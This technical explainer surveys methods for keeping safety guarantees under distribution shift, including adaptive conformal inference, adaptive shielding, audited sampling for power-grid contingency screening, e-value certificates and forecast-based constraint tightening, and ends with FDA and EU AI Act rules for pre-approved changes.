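If no expert can write down a model with a few unknowns, designers can use conformal prediction, which sets a margin for the next prediction error based on the sizes of past ones. Suppose the warehouse robot has predicted its stopping position 99 times, and the designers accept a 10% chance that the next error exceeds the margin. They sort the errors by size and use the 90th smallest as the margin. If old and new errors come from the same process, the next one is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it exceeds the margin at most 10% of the time.

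Drift breaks this argument, since errors on a worn floor will tend to rank high. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, respond by changing the error level that sets the margin after every step:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ × (α − err_t)

Here α is the target miss rate and α_t is the level in use at step t. err_t is 1 if the last error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how fast the level adjusts. A lower level gives a wider margin. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.05, each miss lowers the level by 4.5 percentage points and each success raises it by 0.5, so the level is steady when one step in ten is a miss.

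The long-run miss rate approaches the target whatever the environment does. When we add up the updates over T steps, the intermediate levels cancel, so the gap between the actual and target miss rates is the difference between the first and last levels divided by γT. The levels stay bounded because a level below 0 gives an unlimited margin, which never misses, so the next update raises the level. A level above 1 gives an empty margin, which always misses, so the next update lowers it. The gap is therefore at most (1 + γ)/(γT). With γ = 0.05, it is at most about 0.2 percentage points after 10,000 steps.

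After 100 steps the bound is 21 points, which guarantees very little about a target of 10%. Even over a long run, the target constrains only the average. A rule that set an unlimited margin for nine steps and no margin on the tenth could meet it exactly, with the robot exceeding its margin on every tenth step. The update also responds only after a miss, when any harm has already happened.

Later work averages over shorter periods. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds how far the working level strays from the ideal one within these periods. Gibbs and Candès had a similar bound, but it required a known amount of drift, data from a hidden Markov model and a predictor that nobody retrains. The 2022 result drops all three conditions, though relating it to the ideal level requires a fairly smooth error distribution. Its guarantee is still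 an average over a short period, which is weaker than a guarantee for each step.

### A shield that re-estimates the dynamics

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) uses adaptive margins in a shield for robots whose mass, friction, gravity, damping and inertia vary. The method models the robot's motion as a weighted sum of basis functions, which are pretrained neural networks. After deployment, the system refits only the weights to its latest observations by solving a small least-squares problem, so it can follow a change without retraining the policy or the networks.

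When the robot is close to an obstacle, the shield samples several actions from the policy, predicts where each would lead and gives it a score:

score = predicted safety margin − 2 × L × Γ

Γ is the current conformal bound on the prediction error, and L limits how quickly the safety margin can change with position. When L is 1, an action with a predicted clearance of 0.3 metres passes if Γ is 0.1 but fails if Γ is 0.2. The shield picks at random among the best actions with positive scores. If no action has a positive score, it takes the one with the highest score, which may still be unsafe.

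Their theorem limits the long-run average cost per step to δ + ε(1 − δ), where δ is the chance that a prediction error exceeds its bound and ε reflects how often the robot has no safe action to choose. With δ = 0.02 and ε = 0.05, the limit is about 0.07. The theorem assumes that the conformal bound stays well calibrated, which adaptive conformal inference ensures only on average over time. That is acceptable for a limit on average cost, but it allows the cost to concentrate just after a change.

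Kwon's team tested the method with two simulated robots on four tasks each. They scaled the hidden parameters by factors of 0.3 to 1.7 in training, then tested on values outside that range and added obstacles. The shield, combined with a training penalty on risky actions, balanced safety and reward better than six other safe learning methods, even though those methods received the true parameters and this one had to infer them. The full safety check ran on 7% to 29% of steps, and episodes took 5% to 45% longer to compute. The parameters changed only between episodes, so these tests don't measure how quickly the shield adapts to a sudden change.

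### When the score itself goes wrong

Electricity grids are a clear example of where an adaptive threshold fails. Operators want to know whether the grid would survive the loss of any single line. Fully calculating the effect of an outage is accurate but slow, so they score the outages with a fast approximation and skip those that look harmless. A new controller can push the grid into conditions where the scores are misleading.

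Manoharan (2026), in *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, simulated deployment shift on three public test grids with 118, 300 and 1,354 nodes. The limit was that at most 15% of the skipped outages could overload a line. A threshold calibrated on historical data stayed within this limit on the 300-node grid, but on the other two the rate reached 50% to 86%. An adaptive threshold in the style of Gibbs and Candès did better but still exceeded the limit on those two grids.

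The adaptive threshold failed because adjusting a threshold can't fix scores that are no longer reliable. On the largest grid under stress, in one group of outages that all caused overloads, 97% had scores indicating no overload. Any threshold low enough to skip some outages would also skip dangerous ones, so the adaptive method couldn't bring the rate below about 50%.

Manoharan's method uses the score only to save work and draws its safety evidence from a fresh random sample:

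1. Pick some of the current outages at random and run the full calculation on them.
2. Start with the strictest threshold, which skips the fewest outages. Use the sample to compute an upper confidence bound on the overload rate among those it would skip.
3. If the bound is within the budget, try the next threshold, and stop at the first failure.
4. Run the full calculation on every outage above the last threshold that passed, and skip the rest.

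If 15% or more of the skipped outages were dangerous, the probability that 15 randomly chosen ones would all be harmless would be at most 0.85¹⁵, or 8.7%. If all 15 are harmless, the operator can therefore be 90% confident that fewer than 15% of the skipped outages are dangerous. This holds for any scores, controller or environmental history, because the only randomness comes from the operator's own sampling. A poor score makes the method slower, since more outages need the full calculation.

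In tests where the method assessed one operating state at a time, 0.3% to 1.2% of the outages it skipped without checking caused overloads. It needed 71% of the full calculations on the smallest grid and 25% on the middle one. For the largest, Manoharan reports 23% in one place and 47% in another. In a separate test with larger batches of outages, 5.8% of batches on the smallest grid went over the budget, within the 10% that the confidence level allows, and none did on the other two.

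He also replaced a conventional controller on the 300-node grid with one that minimised cost and ignored possible line outages. The share of outages causing overloads rose from 30% to 61%. The old threshold then let overloads through at a rate of 16.6%, just over budget. The audited method kept the rate at 4.3% but had to run 84% of the calculations.

The certificate limits the rate of dangerous outages, so an individual skipped outage may still be dangerous. The rate is for the whole group below the threshold, including the sampled outages. If the sample makes up a fifth of that group, the guaranteed limit for the unchecked outages is 18.75%. A stricter budget needs a larger sample, and at 5% the method had to check every outage on the smallest grid. A more basic limitation is that the audit works only because a power-flow calculation harms nobody. The warehouse robot has no such calculation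 for its floor, so it would have to drive fast to audit fast driving directly.

### Evidence that can be checked at any time

The robot can still learn about slips while it takes the slow route, and it should find out as soon as the evidence justifies taking the fast one. That means checking the data repeatedly. The error rates of ordinary tests add up with each check, as they did in the replacement tests, but e-values avoid this problem.

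An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence against a hypothesis, built so that its average is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. In that case, the chance that it reaches 20 is at most 5%. E-values from successive steps can be multiplied together, and the chance that the running product ever reaches 20 is still at most 5%, so the designers can check the evidence after every step and stop whenever they like.

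*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* gives an example that fits the robot. The robot tests the hypothesis that the slip probability is at least 0.1 at every step. It starts with evidence of 1 and multiplies it by 1.05 after each step without a slip and by 0.55 after each slip. If the probability is exactly 0.1, the average factor is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so the evidence doesn't grow on average. After 62 steps without a slip, the evidence passes 20 and the robot can reject the hypothesis. One slip cancels about 12 steps without a slip. If the true probability is 0.05, the robot needs at most about 185 steps on average.

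The robot has then shown only that the slip probability was below 0.1 at some unknown moment during the test. In a simulation with stock prices, the tests certified that the probability of a daily loss of more than 2.3% was below 5%. This was true when they certified it, but the probability later rose above 5% again.

To use such a certificate, designers need a limit on how much the risk can have grown since the test began. The fast route stays within the cap up to a slip probability of 0.125. Suppose the slip probability can rise by at most 0.0001 per step and the test took 185 steps. If the probability was below 0.1 only at the start, it could be 0.1185 now, and the certificate is good for about 65 more steps. If the probability can rise by 0.001 per step, as in the earlier example of a gain of 0.01 per episode, it could reach 0.162 during even the shortest test of 62 steps. That is above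 0.125, so the certificate would expire before the robot received it.

### Rechecking a margin at every step

The e-value paper applies this to a safety filter, which adjusts a controller's actions so that a measure of clearance shrinks by no more than a set fraction per step. The filter predicts the next clearance from an imperfect model and subtracts a margin for the model's error. A large margin is safe but slow, and a small one may be unsafe.

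The system starts with a large margin that the designers already know to be safe. It tests several smaller margins at once, counting how often the real clearance falls short of the prediction by more than each margin. When a margin passes, the system keeps its certificate. At every step, it calculates the most that the risk could have grown since that test, given how far the robot's position and action are from those during the test and how fast the outside disturbance can change. It uses the smallest margin whose possible growth in risk fits within a reserve, and goes back to the large margin if none does.

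New tests begin at regular intervals because old certificates become unusable. The designers divide the total error probability among the tests, giving each later test a smaller share. In the slip example, with a total of 5%, the first test would need 76 clean steps and the hundredth about 234, so renewal slows only gradually.

The experiment compared several methods in a simulated maze, with 200 runs each. The limit on the risk of a shortfall was 30% per step, and the e-value method was allowed to exceed that limit, even once, in at most 20% of runs.

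| Method | Average margin, relative to the safe one | Steps that broke the clearance rule | Runs over the risk limit at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe margin throughout | 1.00 | 0.0% | 0% |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 0.22 | 15.8% | 99.5% |
| Quantile tracking, a related method | 0.50 | 8.0% | 65.5% |
| E-values, crude limit on risk growth | 0.97 | 0.1% | 0% |
| E-values, refined limit on risk growth | 0.52 | 7.4% | 0% |

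Both tracking methods aim for an average of 30%, but the table shows that this average is a poor guide to the worst moment of a run. The two e-value rows show that a guarantee at each step can slow the robot. With the crude limit on risk growth, the system almost never left the safe margin and took 54.4 seconds to cross the maze, as long as if it had always kept that margin. The refined limit uses more knowledge of the robot's motion and the shape of nearby obstacles, and cut the time to 51.3 seconds, level with quantile tracking.

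A limit of 30% per step is very loose. The paper also bounds the chance that the robot ever leaves the safe region, and with these settings the bound reaches 100% within a few steps of the first possible certificate. A shortfall doesn't always cause an exit, so the true chance may be far lower, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that.

The guarantee assumes that the large margin is always safe and feasible and that the designers know the limit on risk growth. The researchers found that the robot performed better when they gave it smaller limits than they could justify, so designers may be tempted to set the limit too low.

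### Caution when adaptation is too slow

Some changes are foreseeable, and a system can then become cautious before they arrive. LILAC+, the method in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, forecasts the conditions over the next H steps and computes

ρ = (predicted change per step) / (change per step that the system can handle).

If ρ is above 1, the environment may be changing faster than the system can safely adapt, so LILAC+ tightens its constraints. It estimates the denominator of ρ based on the largest recent change from which the safety layer recovered without using its fallback. One lucky recovery from a large change could therefore make the system overestimate how fast it can safely adapt.

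LILAC+ also turns the remaining safety budget into a limit on each action. Suppose a budget of 1 has to last 50 steps, or 0.02 per step. The method divides this by the sum of 1, a term for predicted risk, and a term for how far ρ exceeds 1. If the risk and ρ terms are both 0.5, the limit falls to 0.01. A separate constraint adjusts the safety rules to current and forecast conditions, so that a car, for example, keeps a longer distance in denser traffic. The system replaces any action that violates an active constraint.

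The tests used a simulated car merging onto a motorway while traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and sensor noise varied. LILAC+ kept the advantage over fixed constraints reported earlier, even under conditions that weren't in its training. But the system could read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator, so detecting a change was much easier than it would be on a road.

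The paper's safety claim applies only if the forecasts are accurate enough, the constraints are valid, the change over the forecast period is bounded, and some safe action exists. These conditions matter most just after an unforeseen break, when the forecast is most likely to be wrong.

### Changes approved in advance

Regulators face a similar problem when a product keeps learning after they have approved it. Reviewing every update would stop the learning, but approving all future versions at once would give little assurance. American and European law both let a manufacturer describe a range of changes in advance and have them assessed together with the original product.

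In the United States, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a "predetermined change control plan" for a medical device. Changes that follow the plan don't need a new submission. In its guidance for devices that use AI, the FDA asks for a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The device must also be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so the original version serves much like a certified baseline. The approval doesn't cover changes that the plan doesn't describe, changes that fail the protocol's tests, or new intended uses, such as moving a tool from detecting one disease to detecting another.

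Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when someone substantially modifies a high-risk system. For systems that continue to learn, it exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined at the first assessment and recorded in the technical documentation. Any other change is substantial if it affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the intended purpose.

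Both rules define the range by the changes the maker makes to the product. Under such a rule, a plan could allow the warehouse robot to switch to the fast route whenever a specified test puts the slip probability below a specified limit. Adding a third route would need a new assessment. A new floor would not count as a modification, because the robot's software would be unchanged. The maker would have to detect the new floor through monitoring, and the plan would help only if its tests used data from that floor.
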